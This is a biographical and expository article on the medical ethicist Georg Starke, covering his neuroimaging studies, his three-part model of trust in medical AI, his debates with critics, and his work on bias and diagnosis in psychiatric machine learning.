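# Georg Starke: career and research on the ethics of medical AI

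## Training, posts and collaborators

Georg Starke is a German physician and philosopher who works on the ethics of medical artificial intelligence (AI) at the Technical University of Munich (TUM). Most of his research is about whether, and under what conditions, doctors and patients should trust medical software when nobody can follow how it reaches a particular decision. He has studied this through philosophical argument and interviews with experts. More recently he has worked on devices that read or stimulate the brain and on software that estimates what an incapacitated patient would have wanted.

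Starke holds doctorates in medicine and philosophy. The first was on fear in the human brain. The second was on machine learning in medicine, with psychiatry as the main case. He gave his earlier brain-imaging work as one reason for choosing psychiatry.

### Medicine, philosophy and the imaging of fear

Starke studied medicine at the Technical University of Munich (TUM), with study stays in Oxford, Buenos Aires and Jerusalem, according to TUM's German-language biography, *Dr. med. Dr. phil. Georg Starke MPhil*. Alongside medicine, he completed a BA at the Munich School of Philosophy and an MPhil in the history, philosophy and sociology of science, technology and medicine at Cambridge. The biography's English version also lists scholarships from the German Academic Scholarship Foundation, the Max Weber Programme and Cambridge's HPS Trust Fund.

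Starke completed his medical thesis in TUM's neuroradiology department in 2020. Its German title translates as "The ventromedial hypothalamus, fear and its regulation in humans". The hypothalamus is a small structure deep in the brain, and in rodents its ventromedial part is involved in defence against predators and aggressive animals of the same species. Starke also co-authored two studies with the Munich group that used functional magnetic resonance imaging, which tracks blood oxygen as an indirect sign of neural activity.

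One of them, *Your presence soothes me* (Mulej Bratec, Bertram and colleagues, 2020), dealt with the calming effect of company. The researchers scanned 31 young women and analysed data from 27, excluding four who had moved their heads too much. On each of two separate days, the women received mild electric shocks or heard fearful screams in half of the trials. On one day, a psychotherapist they had briefly met beforehand appeared on a screen at the start of every trial and spoke a short reassuring sentence. On the other day, they saw scrambled versions of the same videos, in which nobody was recognisable. The women believed that the therapist was speaking live from the next room, though the videos were recordings. At the end of each trial, they rated their feelings from −3 to +3.

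With the therapist present, the average rating after shocks rose from −1.05 to −0.77, and after screams from −0.77 to −0.44. The effect was about 0.3 of a point on a seven-point scale and only just passed the usual threshold of statistical significance (p = 0.038). To investigate how it came about, the researchers used mediation analysis, which tests trial by trial whether a change in brain activity accounts statistically for a change in reported feeling. In the resulting model, support lowers activity in prefrontal and cingulate regions, the response to the shock or scream then weakens in parts of the amygdala and thalamus, and the person feels less bad.

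The evidence for this chain is modest. For an earlier conference poster, *Neural Systems Underlying Successful Emotion Regulation via Social Buffering*, Mulej Bratec, Starke and colleagues searched the whole brain for the link between support and feeling during the unpleasant moment itself, and reported only the thalamus. The published paper added the amygdala, and its main analysis concentrated on those two regions. The scrambled video is also a weak control, because it cannot separate the comfort of a therapist from the effect of seeing and hearing anybody. The team wanted a stranger whom participants would trust, a concern close to Starke's later subject, and checked their choice with a questionnaire on which trust in psychotherapists averaged 4 out of 5.

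The other study was closer to his thesis topic. Rodent experiments had linked different kinds of threat to different circuits, and in *Human threat circuits*, Bertram, Hoffmann Ayala and colleagues (2023) looked for a similar division in 40 women. Participants learned that certain geometric shapes preceded something unpleasant half the time. Depending on the run, this was a painful shock to the wrist, a horror-film clip of a bear leaping at the viewer, or a clip of a man approaching with a knife. The team measured brain activity while the shape was on the screen so that the physical difference between a shock and a film would not distort the comparison.

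The hypothalamus and both amygdalae were more active when participants expected the bear than when they expected the man. The right amygdala was more active when they expected the man than when they expected either other threat. No region responded more to the bear than to pain. Bertram and colleagues cautiously concluded that the circuits known from rodents might also exist in humans. Their participants, like those in the earlier study, were all healthy women, mostly in their twenties.

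### The Basel doctorate

Starke went from Munich to the University of Basel's institute for biomedical ethics, where he held a junior academic post and wrote his second doctorate in about three years. He does not seem to have been a postdoc there. TUM's biographies and *Georg Starke*, a profile from the European network of institutes for advanced study NetIAS, list only one postdoctoral post, which he held later in Lausanne.

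Bernice Elger, Starke's supervising professor in Basel, let him develop a project from his own interests and funded it. Eva De Clercq, his other close adviser, helped with the philosophy and the empirical methods. The resulting thesis, *Trusting Black-Box Algorithms* (2022), collects eight peer-reviewed papers. Elger co-authored six of them, five with De Clercq.

Four of the papers are conceptual. They cover trust in medical AI, algorithmic bias (systematic error or unfairness that disadvantages a group of people), the difference between explaining and understanding a program, and transparency. The paper on trust presents Starke's three-part model of it, and he wrote it with Elger, Rik van den Brule and Pim Haselager, a philosopher of AI at Radboud University in the Netherlands. The other four papers are about psychiatry: an ethical survey of machine learning for schizophrenia, two reports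 on interviews with German and Swiss experts, and a short piece on why trainee psychiatrists still need to know the history of their field. The thesis is therefore a work of empirical bioethics, which combines philosophical argument with data such as interviews with the people concerned.

Basel's science faculty approved the thesis on 22 February 2022, and Starke graduated summa cum laude. Besides Elger and De Clercq, the examiners were Volker Roth, who had encouraged Starke to learn the necessary computer science, and Georg Marckmann, who had published a book on the ethics of computer diagnosis in 2003. The European Association of Centres for Medical Ethics had awarded Starke its Paul Schotsmans Prize while he was working on the project.

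Starke says he chose psychiatry partly for convenience, since he already knew computational methods from psychiatric imaging. He also chose it because psychiatrists have long had to treat an organ whose workings they cannot fully follow, and because neuroscience helped inspire the artificial networks that now raise the same problem. He thinks psychiatrists' habits of acting under uncertainty may be useful to people who think about AI, although he accepts that the analogy between brains and programs is limited.

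### How a program becomes a black box

Machine learning is the name for programs that improve at a task by finding patterns in data instead of following hand-written rules. Starke's example in the thesis is a program that predicts which patients with a major depressive episode will respond to selective serotonin reuptake inhibitors, a common class of antidepressant. The program is an artificial neural network, a chain of layers made up of simple units. The first layer takes in facts about a patient, such as biological measurements, questionnaire scores, the time since the first symptoms and earlier medication. Each unit in the next layer multiplies every incoming number *x* by a weight *w*, adds up the results and puts the sum through a fixed non-linear function σ:

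*y* = σ(*w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*ₘ*x*ₘ)

The outputs of one layer are the inputs of the next, and the last layer gives the classification, responder or non-responder.

At first the weights are more or less random, so the predictions are worthless. Training requires a large group of comparable patients whose response to the drug is already known. The network makes its predictions for them, and an error function *J* measures how far these are from the truth. The training procedure then works backwards through the layers to calculate how the error would change with a small change in each weight, and shifts every weight a little in the direction that reduces it:

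*w*ₜ₊₁ = *w*ₜ − λ · d*J*/d*w*

Here *t* counts the rounds of training and λ, the learning rate, sets the step size. The cycle repeats until the predictions fit the data. The network would still have to perform well on an independent group of patients before it could be useful in a clinic, since a program can fit its training data closely and still fail with new people.

The toy network in the thesis has three intermediate layers and close to 400 weights, while a realistic clinical model may have tens or hundreds of millions. A programmer can print out all the weights and describe exactly how training produced them. But a single weight does not correspond to a medical reason, and a psychiatrist who reads the printout will not learn why a particular patient was classified as a non-responder. A black-box algorithm, in this sense, is a model whose individual decisions people cannot follow, even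 when they know how it was built and trained. Starke almost entirely sets aside software that is opaque because a company keeps it secret or because its users lack technical knowledge.

Because of this opacity, it is unclear who should be held responsible if the network misclassifies a patient and a doctor withholds a drug that would have helped. It is also unclear how patients can give informed consent to the use of a program that neither they nor their doctors understand, or how anyone would notice if it worked worse for some groups than for others.

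Trust had become a popular answer to such worries by the time Starke was writing, largely because a European Commission expert group published guidelines for "trustworthy AI" in 2019. Trust is the attitude of someone who relies on another for a task, at some risk and without complete knowledge. Trustworthiness is the set of properties that justify trust in a person or system. Following the philosopher Onora O'Neill, Starke holds that ethics should aim at trustworthiness, because trust without it may be misplaced.

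### Lausanne, Munich and Freiburg

After Basel, Starke became a postdoc at EPFL, the Swiss federal institute of technology in Lausanne. He was probably there by the end of 2022, since *Human threat circuits*, published on 9 January 2023, lists EPFL's College of Humanities as an author affiliation, almost certainly his.

When he left EPFL is harder to establish. The Fondation Brocher, which hosts visiting researchers near Geneva, lists him as a postdoctoral scholar at TUM on its project page *Trusting Black-Box Algorithms*, with residencies in August 2021 and September 2023. He was still a doctoral researcher in Basel in August 2021, so the job title cannot fit both stays, and it may date from a later update. Starke and Jox's *Potentially Perilous Preference Parrots*, a commentary of June 2024, still gives his affiliation as EPFL, though a journal may print an address that was correct at submission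 but has since changed. His entry in EPFL's publication repository, *Starke, Georg*, gives 12 February 2025 as the end of his affiliation, but that may only be the day an administrator closed the file.

The two posts may well have overlapped, because Starke's closest collaborator, Marcello Ienca, held positions at both universities at once. Ienca works on the ethics of AI and neurotechnology, and EPFL's *Marcello Ienca* describes him as leader of the Intelligent Systems Ethics unit in the College of Humanities. For a conference in October 2024, Ienca (2024), in *The Hybrid Mind*, listed his current positions as group leader at EPFL and deputy director of TUM's Institute for Ethics and History of Medicine. Joint papers from that autumn therefore do not establish when Starke moved to Munich. *HYBRIDMINDS* (Buthut, Starke and colleagues, 2024) lists affiliations with both universities, but Ienca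 alone could account for that. Starke's move therefore falls somewhere between 2023 and February 2025.

| Place | Years | Role | Main collaborators |
|---|---|---|---|
| TUM, Munich | until 2020 | Medical studies and medical doctorate | Satja Mulej Bratec, Christian Sorg |
| Munich School of Philosophy; Cambridge | alongside medicine | BA; MPhil | – |
| University of Basel | about 2019 to 2022 | Doctoral researcher | Bernice Elger, Eva De Clercq |
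| EPFL, Lausanne | from about 2022; affiliation ended February 2025 at the latest | Postdoc | Marcello Ienca |
| TUM, Munich | since some point between 2023 and early 2025 | Senior research associate | Marcello Ienca, Alena Buyx |
| Freiburg Institute for Advanced Studies | winter 2025/26 | Visiting fellow | – |

Starke knew Ienca's work before joining him, and his Basel thesis cites a 2020 article on trust in medical AI that Ienca wrote with Felix Gille and Anna Jobin. Starke and Ienca published their first joint paper, on misplaced trust and distrust, in 2022. In 2024 they edited *Brains and Machines*, a book that treats the ethics of AI and the ethics of neuroscience as one field. They later wrote a short opinion piece on trust, which the Technical University of Munich (TUM) announced in *AI, neurotechnology and society* (2025). By 2026 Ienca was TUM's professor of the ethics of AI and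 neuroscience, as heise online called him in *Brain-Computer Interface*, and Starke works at the chair of that name.

Since his time in Basel, Starke has worked with Ralf Jox, a physician and medical ethicist in Lausanne, on decisions at the end of life. After their sceptical commentary of 2024, they and five colleagues built and tested a patient preference predictor, a model that estimates which treatment a patient who can no longer decide would have wanted. The Technical University of Munich (TUM) presented the result in *Machine Learning–Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025). Starke worked on the same subject as a fellow at the Freiburg Institute for Advanced Studies (FRIAS) in winter 2025/26, while TUM remained his home institution.

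In 2025, Starke published a paper with Alena Buyx, Alexander Sobieska and Kathrin Knochel on using virtual reality to teach epistemic humility, the readiness of doctors to recognise the limits of what they know. When Buyx spoke at a meeting of the International Neuroethics Society, she was director of TUM's institute for the history and ethics of medicine and had chaired the German Ethics Council since 2020.

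Starke was still at TUM in the summer of 2026. DLD, which organised a conference on AI in health in Munich on 12 June that year, lists him at the university's Institute for Ethics of AI and Neuroscience in its profile *Georg Starke*. He also sits on the scientific advisory board of a German research consortium, according to TRR379's *Dr. med. Dr. phil. Georg Starke*.

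## The case for trusting medical AI

When Starke began to write about trust, several philosophers held that people can rely on a medical program but cannot trust it. On their view, official talk of "trustworthy AI" was confused. Starke and three co-authors replied in 2021 by defending the word "trust" and proposing a model that divides trust into three parts. His later papers are less about whether the word fits and more about when trust in a medical program is justified.

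### The objection

The German philosopher Thomas Metzinger sat on the European Commission expert group that wrote the 2019 guidelines for trustworthy AI. When they came out, he called their guiding idea "conceptual nonsense" in a newspaper article, arguing that only humans can be trustworthy or untrustworthy. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Expert commentary* reproduces part of the article, in which he also calls the guidelines the best in the world on the subject. According to AlgorithmWatch's *No red lines*, he also criticized companies for joining ethical debates to delay or prevent legislation, which he called "ethics washing".

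DeCamp and Tilburt applied the conceptual objection to medicine in the same year, calling trust in AI a category error. Hatherley developed the objection further in *Limits of trust in medical AI* (2020) by comparing two people who rely on someone else. A burglar who has noticed that a homeowner leaves at nine every Monday relies on her to do so again. A man in chronic pain visits his GP of 15 years, confident that she will help. It would be odd to say that the burglar trusts the homeowner in the way the patient trusts his doctor.

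Hatherley explains the difference partly by motive. For the political theorist Russell Hardin, to trust someone is to believe they will take your interests into account because they are yours. For the philosophers Annette Baier and Karen Jones, trust requires goodwill. A program has no motives, so it cannot meet either condition. Hatherley also argues from obligation. A patient who trusts a doctor thinks the doctor ought to help, and can blame her if she does not try. If a program misses a diagnosis and the patient dies, people will blame the designers, the supervising doctor or the hospital rather than the program. He concludes that nobody can trust a program any more than they can trust the sun to rise, and he prefers the term "reliable AI". He thinks the point matters in practice because doctors may have to defer to programs that outperform them, and patients would then depend on something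 they cannot trust.

### The reply and the Berlin key

Starke, van den Brule, Elger and Haselager responded to Hatherley in *Intentional machines* (2021). They agree that accuracy alone is not enough for trust, but they deny that only a human being can meet the other requirements.

They begin by pointing out that people speak of trusting bridges, cars and health systems, and they follow Wittgenstein's view that the meaning of a word is usually its use. Hatherley could accept that people talk this way and still say that someone who "trusts" a bridge merely relies on it.

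The authors also object that the critics consider only theories of trust that centre on motives. O'Neill, for example, denies that trust requires goodwill. In another paper from 2021, Starke illustrates O'Neill's position with a neighbour who waters someone's balcony flowers during a holiday. She may find the owner extremely annoying and still water them properly because she likes the view. The example counts against Baier, but the neighbour still has a motive, which a program lacks. Finally, the authors point out that psychologists and engineers have studied trust in robots and automated systems for decades. Van den Brule and Haselager had run such studies themselves. The authors concede that this research uses the word "trust" in a narrow sense.

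They then suppose, for the sake of argument, that trust does depend on motives, and look for motives in machines. They consider that a patient might trust a program indirectly, because she trusts the people who built and regulate it, but suspect that this is only reliance. To defend a stronger kind of trust, they have to treat the program itself as some kind of agent, and for this they turn to the French sociologist Bruno Latour's essay on the Berlin key.

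Tenants in Berlin used this key in the first half of the twentieth century. After unlocking the front door, a tenant could not pull the key back out. She had to push it through the keyhole to the other side, go in, and lock the door behind her to get it back. The shape of the key thus made every tenant lock the door, as the landlord wanted. Latour holds that the key did more than pass on the landlord's wish, since this form of discipline could not have existed without it. He therefore counts the key as a social actor. The authors reason that if a key can be an actor, so can a diagnostic program, and that being non-human therefore no longer rules out trust.

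The argument applies to every designed object, including the stethoscopes and thermometers that Hatherley treats as mere tools, so it gives no special reason to speak of trust in AI. It does not apply to Hatherley's example of the sunrise, because nobody designed the sun. The key also serves the landlord, who presumably chose it because he did not trust his tenants to lock up. Jones's account of trust requires that the trusted party can respond to someone who is counting on it, and the key cannot do this for a tenant.

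The authors acknowledge that their assumption about agency is "rather strong", and suggest "methodological trust" as a possible name for trust in AI, to distinguish it from trust between people. When they apply the idea to medicine, they write of a system's "derived or indirect" intentions, which brings them back towards the indirect trust they had found too weak. They also acknowledge that assigning responsibility for a program's mistakes is hard, but they do not answer Hatherley's argument from obligation.

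Their reply is more convincing as practical advice. A regulator who asked only for reliable AI might test a program's accuracy without looking into the interests of the company that sells it.

### Reliability, competence and intentions

The three-part model is meant to bring those interests in. It borrows from the American philosopher Daniel Dennett, who distinguished three ways of predicting what a thing will do. An observer can take the physical stance and look at what the thing consists of, take the design stance and look at what it is for, or take the intentional stance and treat it as if it had beliefs and aims. Starke and his co-authors match each stance to one part of trust:

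- **Reliability** (physical stance): will the system break down?
- **Competence** (design stance): how well does it perform its task when it is working normally?
- **Intentions** (intentional stance): why does it act as it does, and what motives have people built into it?

Their example is an imaginary program that helps doctors performing a colonoscopy find adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. It gives the most accurate diagnoses available, so doctors have good reason to trust its competence. But it tends to crash mid-procedure, so they also have good reason to distrust its reliability.

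Now suppose that engineers stop the crashes, but the manufacturer also sells follow-up examinations and has set the program to recommend them earlier than the evidence supports. The program still finds growths as well as any on the market, yet a doctor who learns of the arrangement should trust its advice less. The paper lists such financial ties among the things that undermine trust in intentions, along with secrecy about a system's development and systematic bias against groups of patients.

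The authors take the importance of intentions from research on how people judge each other. In 1946 the psychologist Solomon Asch gave students a list of a person's traits that included either "warm" or "cold". Students thought of the warm, intelligent person as wise and the cold, intelligent one as sly. Asch's experiment doesn't show whether patients judge software in the same way, but *Trust in AI-assisted health systems and AI's trust in humans* (2025) attributes continuing hesitancy about medical AI to doubts about its creators as well as the tools. This hesitancy has continued even though the US Food and Drug Administration had cleared 1,016 AI devices by September 2024.

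The match with Dennett is loose. The authors count software glitches as failures of reliability, though a physical inspection would not find them. Dennett's intentional stance is a way of predicting a system by ascribing aims to it, but most of the paper's examples concern the aims of a company. The category of intentions is also broad, covering conflicts of interest, secrecy, bias and explainability. It overlaps with competence, since a program that is biased against a group of patients is usually less competent at treating them.

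The authors treat the three parts as separate axes, so a doctor might trust a system fully on one and hardly at all on another. How much each axis counts depends on the use, the level of risk and the person deciding. The authors want a system to meet acceptable thresholds on all three before it enters the clinic, but they propose no figures and do not say how a hospital should weigh excellent accuracy against a dubious manufacturer. They leave it to experiments to show which combinations occur in real people. They suspect that intentions may matter less in medicine than reliability and competence, because nobody would choose a system that failed on either of those, and regulators might not allow it.

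### Rival accounts and later critics

Other philosophers defended trust in medical AI at about the same time. Juan Durán and Karin Jongsma argue that people can be justified in trusting a black-box algorithm without seeing how it works, provided they have enough evidence that it works well. They call this view computational reliabilism. The evidence can come from verification and validation of the software, tests of its robustness, its record of success and failure, and expert knowledge.

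Starke considers this close to his own position, but objects that the four indicators form a rather formulaic list, which can hardly ever do justice to a particular system. He also cites Thomas Grote's criticism that the list leaves out information a doctor needs for an individual decision, such as how uncertain the program's output is for that patient.

Andrea Ferrario, Michele Loi and Eleonora Viganò describe three layers of trust. In simple trust, a person relies on a system without considering whether it can do the job. In reflective trust, she hands over the task after assessing the system. In paradigmatic trust, experience has confirmed her assessment and she no longer checks. Starke finds this a compelling description of how people deal with AI, but a limited guide to how they should. Simple trust does not depend on whether the system is trustworthy, and he follows O'Neill in warning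 that people who trust without asking about this can suffer badly for it. He adds that Ferrario and Loi have since accepted that unwarranted trust is ethically unacceptable, which narrows their disagreement with him.

Starke claims his model combines the advantages of its rivals. It includes the manufacturer's interests, which are missing from Durán and Jongsma's four indicators, but it is also a short list. Starke says it has room for estimates of uncertainty but does not explain how a doctor should use them.

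Criticism since 2021 seems to have focused more on trustworthy AI in general than on the three-part model. *Making Sense of the Conceptual Nonsense 'Trustworthy AI'* (2022) sides with the sceptics and warns that people who keep using the term risk assigning responsibility to agents that cannot bear it. The warning also applies to Starke's model, because a hospital that speaks of a program's intentions may forget whose intentions they are. A systematic review, *Physicians' required competencies in AI-assisted clinical settings* (2025), reports a proposal to replace trust with "confidence", the belief that what has happened once will happen again. Confidence would cover reliability and competence but not intentions, since a doctor could have complete confidence in the colonoscopy program without considering who profits from its advice.

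### Why disclosure is not enough

Many people expect openness to solve the problem. One version of this idea is that doctors must tell patients whenever they use machine learning. *Are clinicians ethically obligated to disclose their use of medical machine learning* (2025) sets out four arguments for such a duty, among them that the programs put patients' safety at risk and that using them without patients' knowledge violates their rights. Starke is interested in what disclosure achieves. In *The Emperor's New Clothes?* (2021), he criticized a review of psychiatric brain imaging for calling transparency both necessary and sufficient for patient safety and legal certification.

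Starke draws his case against this largely from O'Neill. Patients today receive far more information than in the 1960s, when doctors commonly decided for them, yet public trust in the American medical profession fell from 73% in 1966 to 34% in 2012. Starke tentatively suggests that people who are already suspicious will also distrust any disclosure. If so, disclosure can build trust only where some already exists. The figures fit this explanation but cannot establish it, because much else changed in those decades.

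Disclosure can also mislead. A company may publish so much unsorted data that nobody finds the important part, and O'Neill regards deception, not secrecy, as the real threat to trust. She and Neil Manson give the example of someone who agrees to take lysergic acid diethylamide in a study but would refuse to take LSD, although they are the same drug. A researcher who puts only the chemical name on the consent form has disclosed everything but may still have deceived the participant. Starke thinks publishing a medical program's incomprehensible source code could deceive people in the same way.

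O'Neill's alternative is "intelligent openness", which means that people should be able to access information, understand it, and check and challenge it. For a medical program, Starke suggests listing the factors behind a recommendation, weighted by their influence. A program that follows the course of multiple sclerosis could mark new lesions on the brain scan. Starke wants to keep transparency because the public has come to expect it and openly refusing it could damage trust. Checking is the hardest part of O'Neill's standard to meet, because a patient may be able to read a weighted list but not tell whether it is right, and will usually have to depend on someone who can.

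Starke returned to the subject in *More to Know Could Not be More to Trust* (2025), a three-page commentary whose subtitle calls open communication a "moral imperative" for AI in healthcare. According to the Technical University of Munich's publication list, he and Alexander Sobieska published *Beyond Words* in the journal's next issue. *Beyond Words* extends a pragmatic view of language, which looks at what people do with words in a given situation, to the use of large language models in informed consent. The LSD example shows why this view might matter here, since whether consent is valid depends on what the patient takes the words to mean.

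### Trust for the wrong reasons

In *Misplaced Trust and Distrust*, Starke and Ienca (2022) examine trust by looking at how it goes wrong. They do not expect ethicists of AI to settle what trust is, so they adopt a modest definition from the philosopher Philip Nickel, in which trusting a medical AI means giving it discretion over a medical task. Starke and Ienca add that the user must first have assessed the system. They keep the three-part model as one way to analyze what makes a system trustworthy. They also distinguish internal trustworthiness, which comes from reasoning that people can follow, from external trustworthiness, which comes from rigorous testing and regulation.

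Philosophers have traditionally said that knowledge requires a belief to be justified as well as true. Starke and Ienca make a similar demand of trust. It is not enough that the system deserves it, because the user must also trust it for the right reason. They work through eight cases:

| Attitude | Better reason | Worse reason |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in a trustworthy system | It has passed proper tests or won regulatory approval (justified) | It is convenient to use |
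| Trust in an untrustworthy system | One recommendation happened to match the guidelines | Its makers advertise aggressively |
| Distrust of a trustworthy system | It once gave dangerous advice | The user believes in an antisemitic conspiracy involving the company's head |
| Distrust of an untrustworthy system | Its training data came only from other populations (justified) | The user imagines that the company's head belongs to a secret cabal |

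Only two of the eight are fully justified. The most debatable verdict concerns the patient who trusts a good system because it is convenient. She gets the right drug and comes to no harm, but Starke and Ienca object to her habit because someone who chooses programs for convenience will sooner or later trust a bad one. They also note that a user who checks every recommendation against the guidelines is not trusting the system, since she has given it no discretion.

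Few patients could evaluate a program themselves, but according to the paper, they can rely on approval by the American or European medicines regulator. This is sensible, but it means justified trust in a program will often be trust in the regulator that approved it.

### The expert panel

Starke then tried to find out how much specialists could agree on. *Finding Consensus on Trust in AI in Health Care* (2025), by Starke, Gille and colleagues, reports the results of a process that began with a three-day workshop at EPFL in September 2022. The 18 participants were eleven men and seven women, and sixteen of them worked in Europe. Eight had a background in philosophy and six in computer science, and fewer came from ethics, medicine, social science and public health. Jongsma and Ferrario, whose accounts Starke had criticised, both took part.

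At the workshop, the participants agreed on five cases and on a framework proposed by Felix Gille, a public health researcher in Zurich. For each case, the framework records the setting, the people involved, the ideas and fears that influence their views, what makes the AI trustworthy, and what trust in it leads to. Small groups then wrote up the cases, and the whole panel compared them and commented on drafts. Starke wrote the first full draft. All 18 participants are authors, and "consensus" here means that they all approved the final text.

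The object of trust varies widely across the cases. One program reads chest X-rays and reports on the normal ones without a radiologist. In a Finnish test on about 10,000 images, it flagged 99.8% of the abnormal X-rays but cleared only 36.4% of the normal ones, leaving the rest to radiologists. A system for intensive care predicted 90% of circulatory failures in its test data. The other cases were a website that tracks disease outbreaks, a robotic hand support controlled by brain signals, and software that American hospitals used to decide which patients needed extra care. This last program, from Optum, used past costs as a measure of need and so underestimated how ill Black patients were. The group that studied it thought theories about trust between two individuals were of little help in a large health system, and looked to accounts of trustworthy institutions.

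The panel defined trust much as Starke and Ienca had, as giving an AI system discretionary power over a specific healthcare task. It agreed that people should promote only warranted trust. It asked developers to explain design and training openly and in terms that suit their audience, since a patient and a health economist need different explanations. It asked users to learn a system's limits and consider who bears the risk of using it. The panel also wanted health institutions to focus on deserving trust rather than increasing it, because clever marketing can increase trust without making anything safer. *Trust, Trustworthiness, and the Future of Medical AI*, a 2025 report on a different workshop, similarly criticises accounts of trustworthy AI for focusing on technical requirements and often overlooking institutions and society.

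The agreement has limits, most of which Starke and colleagues acknowledge. They had recruited people who work on trust in medical AI, and so mostly people who think the idea makes sense. Their agreement therefore does not answer Hatherley's objection. The Optum group mentioned theories that reduce trustworthiness to reliability or reject trust in AI altogether, and did not choose between them. No one took part as a patient, nurse or hospital administrator. The panel left distrust for another paper and said little about emotion. After a reviewer raised the point, Starke and colleagues also conceded that their framework does not distinguish trust before using a system from trust that develops with use.

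### Regulation and wider risks

Starke's most specific public statements on regulation are in the panel's report. The panel supports regulating medical AI according to risk, as the European Union's AI Act does, possibly with finer distinctions for healthcare. It also wants the law to settle who is liable for which errors. In its view, developers should prevent systematic errors as far as they can and document where others are likely, while hospitals and doctors should answer for using the systems properly and with enough human oversight. The panel also calls for certification, so that people who trust the certifying body can also trust the product. In their 2022 paper, Starke and Ienca had already asked those writing AI ethics guidelines to consider why people trust or distrust a system.

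He has published little on the dangers of AI outside medicine and neuroscience. None of his titles from 2020 to 2025 listed by the Technical University of Munich mentions human extinction or loss of control over advanced AI. The European guidelines he often starts from hardly cover such risks either, and AlgorithmWatch reports that superintelligence and artificial consciousness ended up in a footnote. Starke came closest to these subjects in *Playing Brains* (2023), written with Stephen Milford and David Shaw, on the ethics of DishBrain, a system that connects living nerve cells to a computer. In their paper, Starke and Ienca also assume in passing that an AI system cannot be harmed, and add "yet" in brackets.

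## Bias, explanation and diagnosis in psychiatric machine learning

Starke's account of trust depends heavily on testing, which requires correct answers to compare a program's output with. In psychiatry, testers often lack such answers. A doctor who suspects type 1 diabetes can rely on a known cause, the destruction of insulin-producing cells in the pancreas, which explains the patient's high blood sugar and why insulin works. No blood test or scan can establish whether someone has schizophrenia. Psychiatrists diagnose it from what patients report and how they behave, and the criteria have changed greatly across editions of the American diagnostic manual, the DSM.

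A program that learns from past diagnoses therefore learns from labels that may be wrong. In *Computing schizophrenia*, Starke, De Clercq and colleagues (2020) call this a "shaky ground truth", ground truth being the technical term for the answers a program learns to reproduce. Predicting the success of a treatment raises a similar problem, because psychiatrists disagree about how to measure success.

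### Three imaginary patients

The paper discusses three imaginary patients, each of whom a psychiatrist has already diagnosed with schizophrenia after an interview. R takes part in a research project in which a program looks for groups among the brain scans of first-episode patients without using labels. It places him in a subtype with a typical loss of grey matter. Another program chooses an antipsychotic for T by analysing his medical records and his brain activity during a learning task, and his psychiatrist prescribes it. This could spare him a long process of trial and error.

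D comes to a day clinic with mild psychotic symptoms. She is also very depressed, sleeps badly and has a severe headache, so her psychiatrist considers depression or a growth in the brain as alternatives to schizophrenia and sends her for a scan. A program analyses the scan and gives a 70% probability of schizophrenia. The psychiatrist takes this as confirmation of the diagnosis and starts medication.

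Starke and colleagues assess such cases using Tom Beauchamp and James Childress's four principles of bioethics: beneficence, non-maleficence, respect for autonomy and justice. Beneficence, the duty to help, counts in favour of D's program. Experts often disagree about schizophrenia, and a program that learned from cases labelled independently by several leading psychiatrists could give a useful second opinion. But the programs in the diagnostic studies that the paper describes distinguished patients from healthy people. D's psychiatrist already knows that D is ill and needs to distinguish schizophrenia from depression.

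Non-maleficence is the duty to avoid harm. If the 70% figure is accurate, three in ten patients with the same result do not have schizophrenia, and the drugs may harm them. Starke and colleagues ask whether doctors should have to commit to a diagnosis before they see the program's result, because prior information changes what doctors notice. Radiologists, for example, miss fewer visible breast tumours when they know a woman carries a BRCA mutation. Doctors also sometimes blame a psychiatric patient's physical complaints on her mental illness, and a computed label might make them quicker to dismiss D's headache.

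Respect for autonomy normally requires informed consent. D had the scan because her psychiatrist wanted to rule out a growth, and nothing in the case suggests that anyone asked her about the program. Her psychiatrist may not understand the mathematics well enough to explain it, and the explanation might distress a patient prone to paranoid fears. Starke and colleagues also want to protect the doctor's judgement, and suggest that doctors discuss any case in which they disagree with the program with their peers. This would not help D, because the program's result matched the diagnosis.

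Justice concerns cost and bias. An expensive scan should bring a measurable benefit over an ordinary assessment, and some patients cannot have one, for instance because of claustrophobia. Schizophrenia diagnoses have long been disproportionately common among African Americans and Latin Americans, arguably in part because of stereotypes. If D belonged to one of these groups and the program had been trained on such diagnoses, it could repeat the doctors' mistake while appearing to confirm it independently. Starke and colleagues therefore want developers to track which factors influence a program and to compare programs trained on different databases.

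They give no verdict on D's case and say that no standard rule determines when a program is permissible. But they reject a blanket ban, and think there may even be a moral obligation to pursue such programs if patients benefit. In 2020 they knew of no established use of machine learning in psychiatric practice. Two years later, in *Explainability as fig leaf?*, Starke, Schmidt and colleagues (2022) cited a first program approved by the US Food and Drug Administration, an aid for diagnosing autism.

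### What psychiatrists should learn

Gauld, Micoulaud-Franchi and Dumas (2020), in *Comment on Starke et al*, asked how psychiatrists could put these principles into practice. They supported teaching AI in medical schools but argued that students also need medical epistemology, the study of how medicine arrives at its knowledge. Techniques change constantly, so they considered it just as important to learn how to build medical theories with AI.

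Starke and his co-authors replied in *Why educating for clinical machine learning still requires attention to history* (2020). They welcomed the comment and insisted that history must stay in the curriculum, using schizophrenia as their example. The two positions complement each other, because a trainee who knows that the criteria for schizophrenia have changed is more likely to ask which criteria were used to produce a program's training data.

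### Judging bias by results

Many people judge whether a program is biased by asking whether it mirrors true differences between groups. *Towards a pragmatist dealing with algorithmic bias in medical machine learning* (Starke, De Clercq and Elger, 2021) examines this common view using two diseases. In the United States, Black patients with symptoms of a mood disorder are much more likely than white patients to be diagnosed with schizophrenia. Lupus, a severe autoimmune disease, is more common in women and in people of African, Asian or Hispanic descent. On the common view, a program may use ethnicity to diagnose lupus but not schizophrenia.

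This only works if someone knows which differences between groups are real. The causes of schizophrenia and lupus are unclear, and doctors diagnose both from lists of criteria. If hospital records show more schizophrenia among Black patients, no one can tell from the records alone whether more of them are ill or doctors have misjudged them. Deleting ethnicity from the data does not solve the problem. A program can often infer it from postcodes or social status, and without it a lupus program might miss more cases in the groups that suffer most from the disease.

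Starke and his co-authors respond by changing what counts as a true answer. On the usual view, a statement is true if it corresponds to a fact. The philosopher William James argued in 1907 that "it is useful because it is true" and "it is true because it is useful" mean the same thing. Critics object that this makes truth depend on people's interests. Starke and his co-authors therefore adopt a newer version by the philosopher of science Hasok Chang. For Chang, a statement is true in a given situation if people need it for an activity whose parts work together to achieve their aim. People who misunderstand their surroundings will not succeed, so wishful thinking cannot make a statement true.

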